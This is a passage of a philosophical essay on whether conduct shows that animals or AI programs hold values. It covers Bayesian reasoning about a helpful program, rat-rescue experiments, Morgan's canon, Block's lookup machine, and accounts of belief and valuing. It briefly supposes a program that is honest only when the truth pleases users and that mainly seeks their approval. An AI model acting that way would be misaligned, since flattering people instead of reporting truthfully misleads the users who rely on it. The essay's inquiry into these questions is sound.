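Her old odds are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose a kind program would write such a warm reply nine times in ten, and so would a program that is not kind, because companies want their programs to sound friendly. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1, so her odds stay at 0.25, the probability stays at 0.2, and she has learned nothing about the program's kindness from the wording. The same would be true if both figures were 0.3, since only their ratio matters.

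Suppose a kind program would miss its target to help her with probability 0.6, and one that is not kind would do so with probability 0.1. The ratio of these probabilities is 6, so the odds that the program is kind rise from 0.25 to 1.5. Ines converts the odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, which gives 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. If the program had closed the conversation at once, the ratio would have been 0.4 / 0.9, and the probability would have dropped from 0.2 to 0.1.

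The cost of the act matters only because it makes the act rare among programs that are not kind. If the company had ordered its program to stay with every stranded passenger, a program without kindness would have stayed too. Once Ines learns of such an order, the ratio goes back to about 1 and the probability to 0.2. People seem to reason somewhat like this. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) followed 22 people who had talked to a chatbot called Day. When they learned the strategy behind its messages, all 22 saw Day differently, and one expected to keep "looking for, like, hooks" in the conversation.

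Messages between people can become weaker evidence in the same way. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), some participants saw a label saying that the sender had used AI to write parts of his message. The researchers predicted that the label would make him seem less warm when he was thanking or apologising, but not when boasting or blaming. According to the paper's subtitle, people think messages labelled this way reveal less about the sender's moral character. That is reasonable if AI makes a graceful apology nearly as easy for someone who isn't sorry as for someone who is.

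If the program does the same for another passenger the next night, Ines can multiply by 6 again, giving odds of 9 and a probability of 0.9, provided that doing it once doesn't make a program that isn't kind more likely to do it again. If a faulty timer kept the program in both conversations, the second night adds almost no evidence that it is kind.

Ines can also treat her own impression as an observation. If any friendly message would have made her feel that the program was kind, the likelihood ratio of her feeling is about 1, and learning where the feeling came from undermines it. If she would have felt it slightly less often with an unkind program, the ratio is slightly above 1 and the feeling is weak evidence.

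With real programs, 0.1 would again be the hard figure to find, because someone would first need another way to tell which programs lack kindness. Researchers who study rats that free trapped companions have a similar problem, since each rival explanation is a way a rat might open the door without caring about its companion's welfare.

### When the conduct is the criterion

Ines also says, "That was helpful." She needed somewhere to sleep, and the program found her a bed. It makes little sense to ask how probable it is that the program would have done this if it had *not* been helpful to her, because finding her the bed she needed is what being helpful amounts to here. She could put 0 in the denominator of the ratio, but that 0 would come from the meaning of "helpful", and no study of programs could have produced it.

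The calculation applies only to a claim that could be false while the conduct stays the same. Once Ines knows what the program did and what she needed, she has nothing left to estimate about whether "it was helpful" is true. She does have a probability to estimate if she is unsure of the conduct itself, for instance if the program reports that it has booked a bed and she has not yet reached the hostel. A confirmation from the hostel would then be evidence that the program met the criterion.

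Suppose a friend objects that Ines calls the program helpful only because it was charming. He may be right about why she first said so. But she can point to the bed, and the charm of the messages gives neither of them a reason to doubt that the bed was there.

"Kind" is harder to classify than "helpful". If a trait is a trend in conduct, as Buss and Craik treated it, the figures 0.6 and 0.1 are about how well one night represents the longer record, and enough nights would settle whether "kind" applies. If kindness requires concern for the passenger, more nights could at best bring the probability closer to 1.

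## Rats that free trapped rats: from helping to valuing another's welfare

A rat may let its cagemate out of a tube without caring about it, just as the program may have found Ines a bed without being kind. Experimenters can at least test a rat's motives by changing the tube, the door and the company one at a time. Researchers in several laboratories have done so since 2011, and they still disagree about what the rats want.

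### The tube and the chocolate

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, shut one rat in a narrow plastic restrainer and let its cagemate run free outside. The free rat could release the other by pushing the restrainer's door hard enough to tip it over. Each pair had one session a day for twelve days. In trial runs, some rats had stopped trying after failing on the first few days, so the experimenter opened the door halfway if the free rat had not opened it by a set time. Only openings the free rat made before then were counted.

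Of 30 rats with a cagemate trapped in a tube, 23 became "openers". They took about a week to learn to open the door, and by the end they released the cagemate within minutes. Only 5 of 40 control rats became openers: 2 of 20 with an empty tube, 1 of 8 with a toy rat in the tube, and 2 of 12 with an empty tube and a cagemate behind a perforated screen. At first the free rats froze when the door fell. Later they pushed it up with their heads every time and no longer froze, so they seem to have expected it to fall.

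Nine other rats had a choice of two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. From the sixth day, they opened both about equally fast. Six rats given an empty tube and a chocolate tube opened the chocolate tube sooner. In about half of the trials with a cagemate, the freed rat got some of the chips, which Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues call sharing. A rat determined to keep the chocolate could have eaten it before freeing the cagemate, but a rat that didn't plan ahead would also have lost some. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026) discusses an adapted case in which a hungry rat frees its cagemate before touching the chocolate. That behavior would be more impressive, but the nine rats didn't consistently free the cagemate first.

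Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that the rats acted to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". The researchers favoured empathy as the explanation, but granted that nobody can prove the motive of an animal that can't speak.

### Company and strangers

A free rat might open the tube because it wants company. To test this, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues used a tube that let the trapped rat out into a separate arena. Nine rats kept opening the tube for a cagemate for about four weeks, and eventually stopped opening it when it was empty. But all nine had first learned the task in an arena where opening the tube brought the cagemate to them. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* (2016) calls this a major confound, since the earlier experience may have affected their later behavior.

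Alan Silberberg and colleagues tested rats without that experience. These rats took much longer to open the door when the cagemate came out somewhere else, and they did not keep opening it, according to *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024), which Silberberg co-wrote. In another of his tests, operating the door no longer freed anyone, yet the rats tried as often as before. If they had been opening the door to free a companion, they should have stopped. But those rats already had practice with the door, so habit may explain this result as well as the one Silberberg was criticising.

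Another way to separate the two motives is to offer company that doesn't depend on helping. Heslin and Brown (2021) did this and found no preference for helping. Other researchers had reported that rats let a soaked rat out of a pool onto dry ground but left the door shut when the pool was dry, which looks like a response to need. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues also found that rats preferred to release a wet rat, but traced the preference to the released rat's company and the attraction of being near the water.

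Rats are more likely to free a trapped rat if they have lived with others of its strain. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, found that 10 of 12 Sprague-Dawley rats learned to free strangers of their own strain, but only 4 of 16 learned to free strangers of the Long-Evans strain, which they had never met. Among rats that had spent two weeks in a cage with one Long-Evans rat, 8 of 12 freed Long-Evans strangers. Of Sprague-Dawley rats raised from birth by Long-Evans mothers, 5 of 8 freed Long-Evans strangers, but only 1 of 8 freed strangers of their own strain.

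Familiarity evidently matters here, and relatedness by itself does not. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues take this result as a sign of empathy that extends only to familiar kinds of rat. A desire for company explains it about as well. Rats that did not open the trap fought more with the other rat once it was out, and a rat has little reason to release an animal it is likely to fight.

The most recent experiment bears on both questions. Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, put a clear, perforated divider between the free rat and the space into which the trapped rat escaped. Five of 8 rats became openers for a cagemate, 4 of 8 for a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, and none of 8 for an empty tube. If the presence of a trapped rat made no difference, there would be a less than 1 per cent chance of all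 nine openers being among the sixteen rats tested with one. In a second, larger group, 31 of 56 became openers, again with no clear difference between cagemates and strangers. The divider let a rat free a stranger without having to meet it, which may be why more rats freed strangers in the first group than in 2014, but with only eight rats tested with strangers, the increase could also be chance.

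This is the best reply to Silberberg so far. The rats that freed cagemates got faster over the twelve days, which suggests that they learned the task with the divider in place. A defender of the company explanation can say that a freed rat behind a perforated screen is still some company, but the two rats were further apart after the release than before it, which is odd if one freed the other to be near it.

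Ruzal and colleagues also dampened the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system, in eight rats learning the task without a divider. The rats sniffed and followed the freed rat less, but five of them still became openers. This evidence against the company explanation is weakened by the fact that the rats received the drug on only a few of the test days and could have learned on the others. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior* (2025) reports that openers were more sociable than non-openers even before they opened the door, as the company explanation would predict. But in the same study, inhibiting certain oxytocin neurons made rats less sociable without significantly reducing how often they helped.

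### Curiosity, burrows and habit

Curiosity about the trapped rat might explain why the free rats opened the door in the first few days, but Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues argue that it would have worn off in the separate-arena test, where the rats kept opening the door for weeks. Curiosity about the tube is harder to rule out. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* (2019) attributes similar behaviour in mice to interest in the restraining device, and rats are burrowing animals that may like tubes.

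Nugroho and colleagues locked eight rats in the same model of tube for about eighteen minutes a day over four or five days, and then left it open. The rats spent about 20 per cent of the next session inside, although the tube took up only 6.6 per cent of the floor. Rats that had never been locked in spent about 40 per cent of the session there, but with eight rats in each group the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that the tube does not seem to distress rats. If they are right, a free rat that opens the tube is not responding to the trapped rat's distress.

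Their hamster results are a reason for some caution. Hamsters that had always been free to leave were inside the tube in about 44 of 120 photographs, while hamsters that had been locked in during earlier sessions were inside in 8. Nugroho and colleagues suggest that the second group was bored with the tube. But an animal may like an open tube and still dislike being shut in it, just as a person may like their bedroom and still object to being locked in. An attraction to tubes also doesn't explain why so few rats in 2011 learned to open an empty one.

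Habit may explain some of the door-opening. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020) reports that after a series of trials with a trapped rat, free rats went on opening the box when it was empty. Another rat's presence may lead them to learn the task, which then becomes routine. But Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, trained rats to open the door before putting a cagemate inside, and the rats still opened it sooner and more often for a cagemate than when the box was empty. The trapped rat therefore makes a difference even after the habit has formed.

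### The free rat's own distress

Someone on a train may comfort a crying baby only because she can't stand the noise. A rat might likewise free its cagemate to end its own discomfort. In 2011 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues considered one such motive, stopping alarm calls, but thought it unlikely because only about 15 per cent of sampled recordings contained them. That doesn't rule out discomfort from smells, from the other rat's struggling, or from catching its fear.

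Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016), in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, gave midazolam, a drug doctors use to calm anxious patients, to rats that could free a cagemate trapped in a tube. Rats on a high dose freed their cagemate on an average of 1 of 12 days, compared with 4 for rats injected with salt water. To check that the drug hadn't just made the rats sleepy or clumsy, the researchers put chocolate in the tube instead of a cagemate. Rats on the high dose opened it on 5 days, and the salt-water rats on 2. Nadolol, which blocks part of the body's stress response but does not enter the brain, had no effect on helping. The researchers conclude that a rat must be emotionally affected by the other's distress to help.

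They also argue that the result counts against the explanation that rats open the door for company, since a rat that wanted company would have opened the door for a trapped rat as readily as for chocolate. But the drug may make rats less interested in company. It may also make chocolate taste better, as they acknowledge, in which case the chocolate test could hide a general loss of motivation.

Even if rats must be upset in order to help, this doesn't show whose distress they are trying to end. A rat calmed by a drug would probably help less whether it cared about the trapped rat or only wanted to stop feeling upset itself. So the result gives little reason to favor one explanation over the other.

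In a further test, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues taped the tube shut for forty minutes and measured a stress hormone in the free rats. The rats with the largest rise were later the slowest to open the door. If the rats were trying to relieve their own distress, one might expect the most distressed to be the quickest. The researchers suggest that moderate stress promotes helping and high stress prevents it. That is plausible, but the self-relief explanation could still be true, because the most distressed rats may have been too frightened to act.

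A better test would give the free rat another way to end its discomfort. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Batson had people watch a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks, and he let some of them leave early. Among those who could leave, most who felt for her still offered to take her place, while those who were mainly upset were more likely to leave. If a rat opened the tube instead of taking an easy exit, relieving its own discomfort would be a less likely motive, though it might still want company.

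### Helping, being disposed to help, and caring

The claim that the free rat *helped* needs the least support. *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* (2025) gives the example of the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off other fish. It eats them because it is hungry, but the other fish still benefit. If the trapped rat is better off outside, the free rat helped it, whatever its motive. The findings of Nugroho and colleagues threaten both this claim and the one about empathy, because a rat that was comfortable in the tube may have gained little from its release. However, in the 2014 study about 30 per cent of the trapped rats opened the door from the inside, and the experimenters had to put them back and block it, which suggests that at least those rats wanted to get out.

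Many rats also have a fairly steady disposition to free others. In the 2016 study, after 78 of 81 door openings by rats that had received no injection, the rat opened the door again the next day. If Silberberg is right, these rats are disposed to seek company, and they free another rat only when that brings the two together. The divider experiment counts against this, since about half the rats released another without being able to join it. A disposition to free trapped rats is still quite narrow, and none of these experiments show that the same rats would help in other ways.

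Opening the door is weak evidence that the free rat *values* the other's welfare, because a rat that wanted company might well do the same. Opening it when a divider keeps the rats apart is better evidence, though a rat that wanted to stop its own distress might do that too. A rat may also have more than one motive, so showing that rats want company does not show that they don't care about each other's welfare. Showing that the tube is harmless would not show this either, since a rat could care about its cagemate and be mistaken about what the cagemate needs. The experiments make it fairly likely that something about the other rat's being trapped moves the free rat to act, but they give much less reason to think that the free rat wants the other to be well for the other's sake.

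### Morgan's canon

Nugroho and colleagues support the company explanation with Morgan's canon, a rule the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. It forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him put his head through the railings again and again until he happened to lift the latch, and then gradually get better at it. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

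Morgan did not defend the canon as a preference for simple explanations, though people often describe it that way. He thought the simplest explanation of a dog's behaviour might be that the dog reasons as we do, and that a simple explanation need not be true. He also allowed explanations that appealed to a higher faculty when there was independent evidence that the animal had it.

Both sides of the rat debate claim the simpler account. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues called theirs the most parsimonious in 2011 and again in 2016. It explains the door-opening by a single motive, while their critics combine a desire for company, the attraction of tubes and the effects of practice. The critics can reply that all three are already known in rats, whereas concern for others would be an addition. The account with the fewest motives may not be the one that relies on the lowest faculties, and the desire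 for company isn't obviously a "lower" faculty than catching another's fear.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that the canon guards against crediting an animal with a mental state it lacks, but makes observers more likely to miss one it has, because it always favours the lower explanation. The primatologist Frans de Waal calls the tendency to miss such states "anthropodenial". He argues that when closely related species behave alike, it is simpler to suppose that they inherited the same psychology than that each evolved its own. This argument is stronger for chimpanzees than for rats, whose ancestors separated from ours much earlier. But all mammals care for their young, and concern for others may have begun with that care.

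Simon Fitzpatrick proposes dropping Morgan's canon and choosing whichever explanation the evidence supports, or none if it favours none. That seems right for the rats. Morgan's experience with Tony is a good reason to look for accidental learning, and Silberberg was right to test untrained animals. But when the experiments support two explanations about equally well, calling one of them lower is not additional evidence for it.

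### Can a rat act for a moral reason?

Better experiments might show that a rat frees its cagemate because the cagemate's distress troubles it, and not to gain company or relief. That would still leave open whether the rat acts for a moral reason. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that some animals do act for such reasons. He distinguishes moral agents, who are responsible for what they do, from moral subjects, who are sometimes moved by moral considerations. He thinks animals can be moral subjects without being responsible for their actions or able to think about their motives.

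The reasons Rowlands has in mind are emotions such as compassion. In his view, an emotion can have moral content even if the one who feels it couldn't state that content. If a dog is distressed by another's suffering and its distress is not misplaced, then the suffering really is bad. The dog needs only a reliable sensitivity to what makes situations good or bad, not the thought "this is bad", and others can judge whether it has responded well. Rowlands illustrates this with a character based on Prince Myshkin, who is kind all his life because other people's suffering saddens him, but who never examines his feelings. It is hard to deny that this man acts from kindness.

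Christine Korsgaard has defended the opposing view, which comes from Kant's tradition, in recent decades. She holds that an animal is aware of what it wants but, unlike a human, cannot ask whether wanting it is a good reason to act. On her view, morality begins with the ability to answer that question, because only an agent with this ability governs itself by what it thinks it ought to do. A rat moved by its cagemate's distress would act as a kind person does, but its motive would not be moral, since the rat could neither endorse nor reject it.

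Rowlands replies that this overstates the power of reflection. If a motive can control an agent, so can the agent's judgement of that motive, and a third level to assess the second would only repeat the problem. This is a good reply to the claim that reflection creates control, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that reflection lets agents correct themselves. A person who noticed that she helped only people who resembled her former flatmates could ask whether the resemblance was any reason to help them. The Sprague-Dawley rats that left Long-Evans strangers in the tube could not ask this. Two weeks in a cage with a Long-Evans rat led other Sprague-Dawley rats to free such strangers.

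That real difference between rats and people is a reason not to blame the rats. But it seems a poor reason to deny that a rat could act from compassion when it does open the door, because most kind people don't assess their motives before they help either. Korsgaard can answer that people could assess them. The dispute is then over whether an unused ability can affect what moved someone to help. For Markovits, who judged the shopkeeper only by the reason he acted on, it cannot.

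## Block's lookup machine: what a system must have inside to hold a value

Researchers who disagree about what a rat wants usually assume that it wants something, but with a program the first question is whether it wants anything. In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would talk as sensibly as a person but, he argued, could not think. If he is right, a program could say everything an honest and considerate person would say without having anything inside it that could care about anyone.

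### Aunt Bertha on tape

The machine has to keep up an hour of typed conversation. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations of that length is finite, though enormous. A team of programmers records every one in which one party's contributions all make sense. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block suggests that they might make the replies convincing by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine only looks up replies in these records. When someone types a sentence, it finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. When the person answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types out the fourth, and so on.

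This machine would respond sensibly to whatever anyone typed, and to anything else they might have typed instead. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and the machine only looked it up. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to think or reason. He concludes that it depends partly on how a system produces its behavior, not only on what the system does or would do in other circumstances.

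Block allows that systems built differently from us can think. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds process information quite differently, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He claims only that a system isn't intelligent if it produces its sensible replies by looking them up. He admits he can't say much about what kind of processing would be enough.

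Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The chess program that secretly copied a stronger one did much the same.

Redescribing what Block's machine does doesn't remove the need to know what causes its behavior. Someone might reply that Block has misdescribed his machine, and that perhaps it isn't really answering anyone, just as a suitor who recites verses whispered by a friend isn't wooing in his own words. The machine's conduct would then show that it can't think, and its inner workings would be beside the point. But the verses sound the same whoever composed them, so we can call them borrowed only if we know where they came from. Likewise, we can say that the machine isn't really answering only if we know how its replies are produced.

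Block needed such an elaborate machine because philosophers' simpler arguments against treating desires or pains as patterns of behaviour don't work for intelligence. Someone who wants an ice cream will take one only if she realises that it is ice cream and has no stronger wish, such as to avoid owing a favour, so the same behaviour can come from different combinations of beliefs and desires. Similarly, a good enough actor can show every sign of pain without feeling any. Block accepts these arguments, but points out that anyone who could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would seemingly have to be intelligent.

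Valuing honesty looks more like being in pain. A program that wanted only its users' approval could tell the truth as long as the truth pleased them, much as Kant's shopkeeper charged fair prices, and it might have to be very clever to do so. That case already shows that conduct can mislead us about a value. Block's machine raises the earlier question of whether the conduct has to come from something with motives at all.

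### Twenty-seven seconds

Block considers the objection that nobody could build his machine. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them, the programmers would have to handle 10^1500 strings, far more than there are particles in the universe.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a conversation such a machine could manage if it used all the storage that physics allows. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, which comes to 16.67 bits a second. What someone says in *t* seconds can then take about 2^(16.67*t*) different forms, and the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each. With a store of *N* bits, the longest conversation it can manage is

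*t* = log₂(*N*) / 16.67 seconds

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, considers a store that fills the universe and holds one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^−35 metres across. He calls this a gross overestimate. It gives an *N* of about 5 × 10^183 and limits the conversation to about 37 seconds. Such a store would also be far too slow, because signals from its outer parts would take billions of years to arrive. Allowing for the speed of light reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, would run out in under six seconds.

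Better engineering would hardly help, since each extra second of talk multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000. Restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, as Block suggested, would gain little, because Shieber's figure of 5 bits a word already amounts to a choice among only 32 equally likely words. Block also suggested combining a smaller store with tricks like ELIZA's and aiming only to match an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening. This is harder to rule out by calculation, but the more the machine relies on such tricks, the less obvious it is that it has no intelligence.

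Block's main answer is that none of this matters. He is attacking the claim that being intelligent *is* being able to respond sensibly, and one coherent case of sensible responses without intelligence is enough to refute it. He adds that his machine would break laws of physics at most, not laws of psychology, since the amount of information that fits into a space depends on things like the speed of light. He is assuming that our concept of intelligence settles whether something physically impossible would be intelligent. People learned the word from dealing with each other, and some may have no firm view about a machine bigger than the universe.

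Shieber accepts that passing a test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but he argues that a test can still reveal whatever else intelligence requires. His *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) stresses that he assumes nothing beyond the laws of physics. The two positions are compatible if Block is talking about grounds and Shieber about evidence. An hour of sensible talk is overwhelming evidence that a system isn't looking up its replies, even if such talk isn't what makes the system intelligent.

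Shieber's argument rules out a machine that fakes thought by looking up replies, because it would need a physically impossible amount of storage. The argument does much less to rule out a machine that pretends to hold a value, because a program that can already think may need hardly any more memory to pretend to value honesty than to value it.

Small lookup machines do exist. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a network to add as people do on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network first memorised the sums it was trained on, so it got all of those right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method that also worked on new sums, and had dropped the memorised answers. Someone who tested it only on the original sums would have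 noticed no change.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) deny that language models are literally lookup machines like Block's. The models memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they write text that isn't in their training data. A sceptic can still say that the models only fill in gaps between familiar examples. Millière and Buckner take this objection seriously because a model that succeeds at a task sometimes fails when someone rewords it.

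### Pattern, disposition or inner state

Philosophers who agree on everything a system does may still disagree about what would make it true that it wants or believes something.

*Interpretationists* say that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best explains its behaviour. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to succeed. In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even with some errors. We can predict a neighbour's next walk from "She has run out of tea and wants some" with much less information than we would need to predict it from her atoms. On this view, the whole of a system's actual and possible conduct is the ground for attributing beliefs and desires to it, and any single act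 is evidence about the rest.

Interpretationists therefore have trouble denying that Block's machine has a mind. If Bertha loves her garden and distrusts her nephew, that description predicts the machine's replies and is far shorter than the tape, so the replies have the required pattern. Dennett thought that wherever this way of predicting works, we will in practice find states inside the system that deserve to be called representations. But he didn't think these states are what make the attribution true.

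Donald Davidson also tied belief to interpretation. He held that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to know about what a speaker believes. But his interpreter also has to see which objects and events prompt the speaker's words. No garden has ever prompted the machine to write "garden", so Davidson had a reason to deny that it means anything by the word. He could deny this only by counting some causes as part of what the interpreter observes.

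*Dispositionalists* say that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer typically would. In Eric Schwitzgebel's example from *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to go there when she wants a beer and to feel surprised if she finds none. Schwitzgebel began from Ryle's account of belief, but in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) he added dispositions to have experiences and to draw conclusions, which he does not reduce to behaviour. So dispositions to act are part of the ground, and what a person does is evidence of all these dispositions. Block's machine is disposed to say the right things about the fridge, but it draws no conclusions and presumably feels no surprise, so at best it resembles a believer in one respect. A dispositionalist who counted only behaviour would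 have to say that it resembles a believer more closely.

For *representationalists* such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a belief is an inner state that represents something and plays the right causal role in the system, so conduct is only evidence of belief. The machine's tape contains the sentence "There is beer in the fridge", but the sentence isn't a belief, because it never combines with a desire for beer or changes when somebody drinks the last bottle. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make the causal role more definite by saying that psychological generalisations about how beliefs are acquired, stored and changed determine which states count as beliefs. The machine stores sentences, but it never learns anything or revises what it stores.

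Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, objects that this turns "a cartoon sketch of the mind" into a commitment about how minds are built. One of his complaints is that representationalists have trouble specifying which representations play the relevant causal role. That worry seems fair for human beings, because nobody can yet identify such representations in their brains. It doesn't support attributing values to the lookup machine, because we know exactly how the machine works.

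These accounts are mainly about belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, like Schwitzgebel, assume that a good theory of belief will fit other attitudes too, and desire is an obvious candidate. But valuing something takes more than desiring it, because people want plenty of things they don't value.

### From preferring to valuing

At eleven every night, a woman trying to give up smoking may prefer a cigarette to no cigarette. Her choices are consistent and easy to predict, but she would not say she values smoking. Researchers have measured consistent choices between outcomes in language models, and these may likewise reveal only preferences rather than values.

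Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in caring which of their desires move them to act. For example, a smoker may want to act on her desire to quit rather than her craving for a cigarette. Frankfurt calls a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on a "wanton", and he thought that all non-human animals and very young children were wantons. On a similar account of valuing, we value what we want if we also endorse being moved by that desire.

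Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a desire about desires is only one more desire, and asked why it should have special authority. He held that valuing something means judging it worth having or doing. He imagined a squash player who has just lost badly and wants to smash his opponent's face with his racquet, though he sees nothing good in doing so. Watson later conceded that people sometimes fail to value what they judge to be best, so judging something good may not be enough for valuing it.

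David Lewis wanted to explain what it is for something to be valuable in terms of what people would value in suitable conditions, so he could not define valuing as judging something to be valuable without circularity. In 1989 he proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. But Frankfurt had described a doctor who wants to crave a drug to understand his addicted patients, and has no wish to take it. By Lewis's formula, this doctor values the drug. The obvious repair is to count only what someone wants to desire for its own sake.

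In his 2010 account of valuing, Samuel Scheffler points out that we can believe something is valuable without valuing it ourselves, as when someone agrees that beekeeping is a fine pursuit but never thinks about it again. On his account, a person who values beekeeping also has feelings that depend on how it goes, regards those feelings as appropriate, and treats facts about it as reasons to act.

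Applied to the rat and the choir's accounting program, the four accounts make rather different demands:

| Account | For a rat to value its cagemate's welfare | For a program to value honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frankfurt | It wants its concern for the cagemate to move it, whatever else it wants | It wants its inclination to report errors to win when it is also inclined to please |
| Watson | It judges that the cagemate's being well is a good thing | It judges that honest answers are worth giving |
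| Lewis | It wants to want the cagemate to be well | It wants to want to be honest, even if at the moment it would rather not be |
| Scheffler | It believes the cagemate's welfare matters, is upset when things go badly for it, regards this as appropriate, and treats the closed door as a reason to act | It believes honesty matters, has feelings about lies, regards them as appropriate, and treats "that figure is wrong" as a reason to speak up |

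None of the experiments on trapped rats comes near showing that rats meet the first three requirements. A rat may have some of what Scheffler requires, since its distress could be a feeling and its pushing at the door could be a response to a reason, but there is no sign that it regards the distress as appropriate. A language model will readily write that honesty is worth having, which at least looks like one of Watson's judgements, but its feelings are the most doubtful part of the case that it has values. If having a value only means caring about something in a way that guides choice, the rat has a much better chance of having one.

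Conduct could be evidence of the desires about desires that Frankfurt describes if a system had some control over itself. It would be some evidence of such desires if a program noticed its own tendency to flatter and, without anyone suggesting it, asked its developers to remove that tendency. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, counts this kind of self-reflection among the conditions for being a person, partly because a system that can assess its own goals might change them. When the paper was written, Ward knew of no tests for such self-reflection in AI systems and thought it unclear whether any existing system was capable of it.

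### Does a language model want anything?

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet the conditions that existing theories set for beliefs and desires. They consider the evidence for inner representations strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a board. A second program could identify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity alone, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The model also played well from an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training.

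Evidence that the models *want* anything is weaker. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An older version of ChatGPT made higher offers as the proposer if it had already played the responder. Programs that write software are better evidence. They break a task into steps, test their work and change the plan when something fails. An interpretationist would naturally say they want to finish the job. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and they typically start each session without memories of the last.

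Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability. Slightly rewording a request can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own desires, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or the varied behaviour might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

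The first reply may support attributing desires to the model, but it gives less support for attributing values. If the program "values honesty" only until the treasurer closes the window, she has learned very little about how it will treat her next week. The second reply gives the model a lasting concern, but that concern is pleasing the user rather than honesty.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists, because researchers can examine everything inside a model. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject this approach, and say in one heading that studying a model's mechanisms can't help us discover its mental states. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands when someone asks it for the capital of France, and argue that it is a complete cognitive agent. They have a good reply to people who call such models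 "just autocomplete". A van Gogh is pigment in oil, but nobody should conclude that it is just pigment in oil. They also deny that strange mistakes show the absence of a mind, since children make them all the time.

But someone chatting to Block's machine would also observe that it understood the question about France. If Block is right, that observation would be false, so Cappelen and Dever need a reason to trust the same observation about the model but not about the machine. One such reason is that the lookup machine is physically impossible. Even if the model does understand the question, that is much less than valuing an honest answer to it. The comparison with children doesn't fully deal with instability either. A four-year-old who forgets what she was doing is still the same child an hour later, with much the same attachments, whereas it is unclear whether the model's many conversations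 share anything comparable.

### An ethics of its own

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a higher standard. Lu proposes that an AI has its own ethics, rather than one engineers gave it, only if it can work out which moral principles to follow, intend to do what they require, and revise them when it finds that they conflict. Lu defines these capacities by what the system can do, so it needn't be conscious, and offers them as a working threshold for inquiry rather than a final account of what a moral subject is. Lu thinks current language models fall short because they produce moral sentences by predicting the next word and adjust their answers because training rewards them for it.

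The argument about prediction is weak. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer from a model's training to predict words that predicting words is all it does. The argument about reward is hard to reconcile with Lu's own main example. Lu contrasts the chess computer Deep Blue, which relied on rules people supplied, with the Go program AlphaGo, which found new strategies that professionals went on to study. But AlphaGo learned by playing games in which winning was the reward. Lu doesn't think this stops its insight from being its own, so it is unclear why the same kind of training should stop a model's principles from being its own. Lu would do better to base the argument on whether a model derives and revises principles, which researchers could test.

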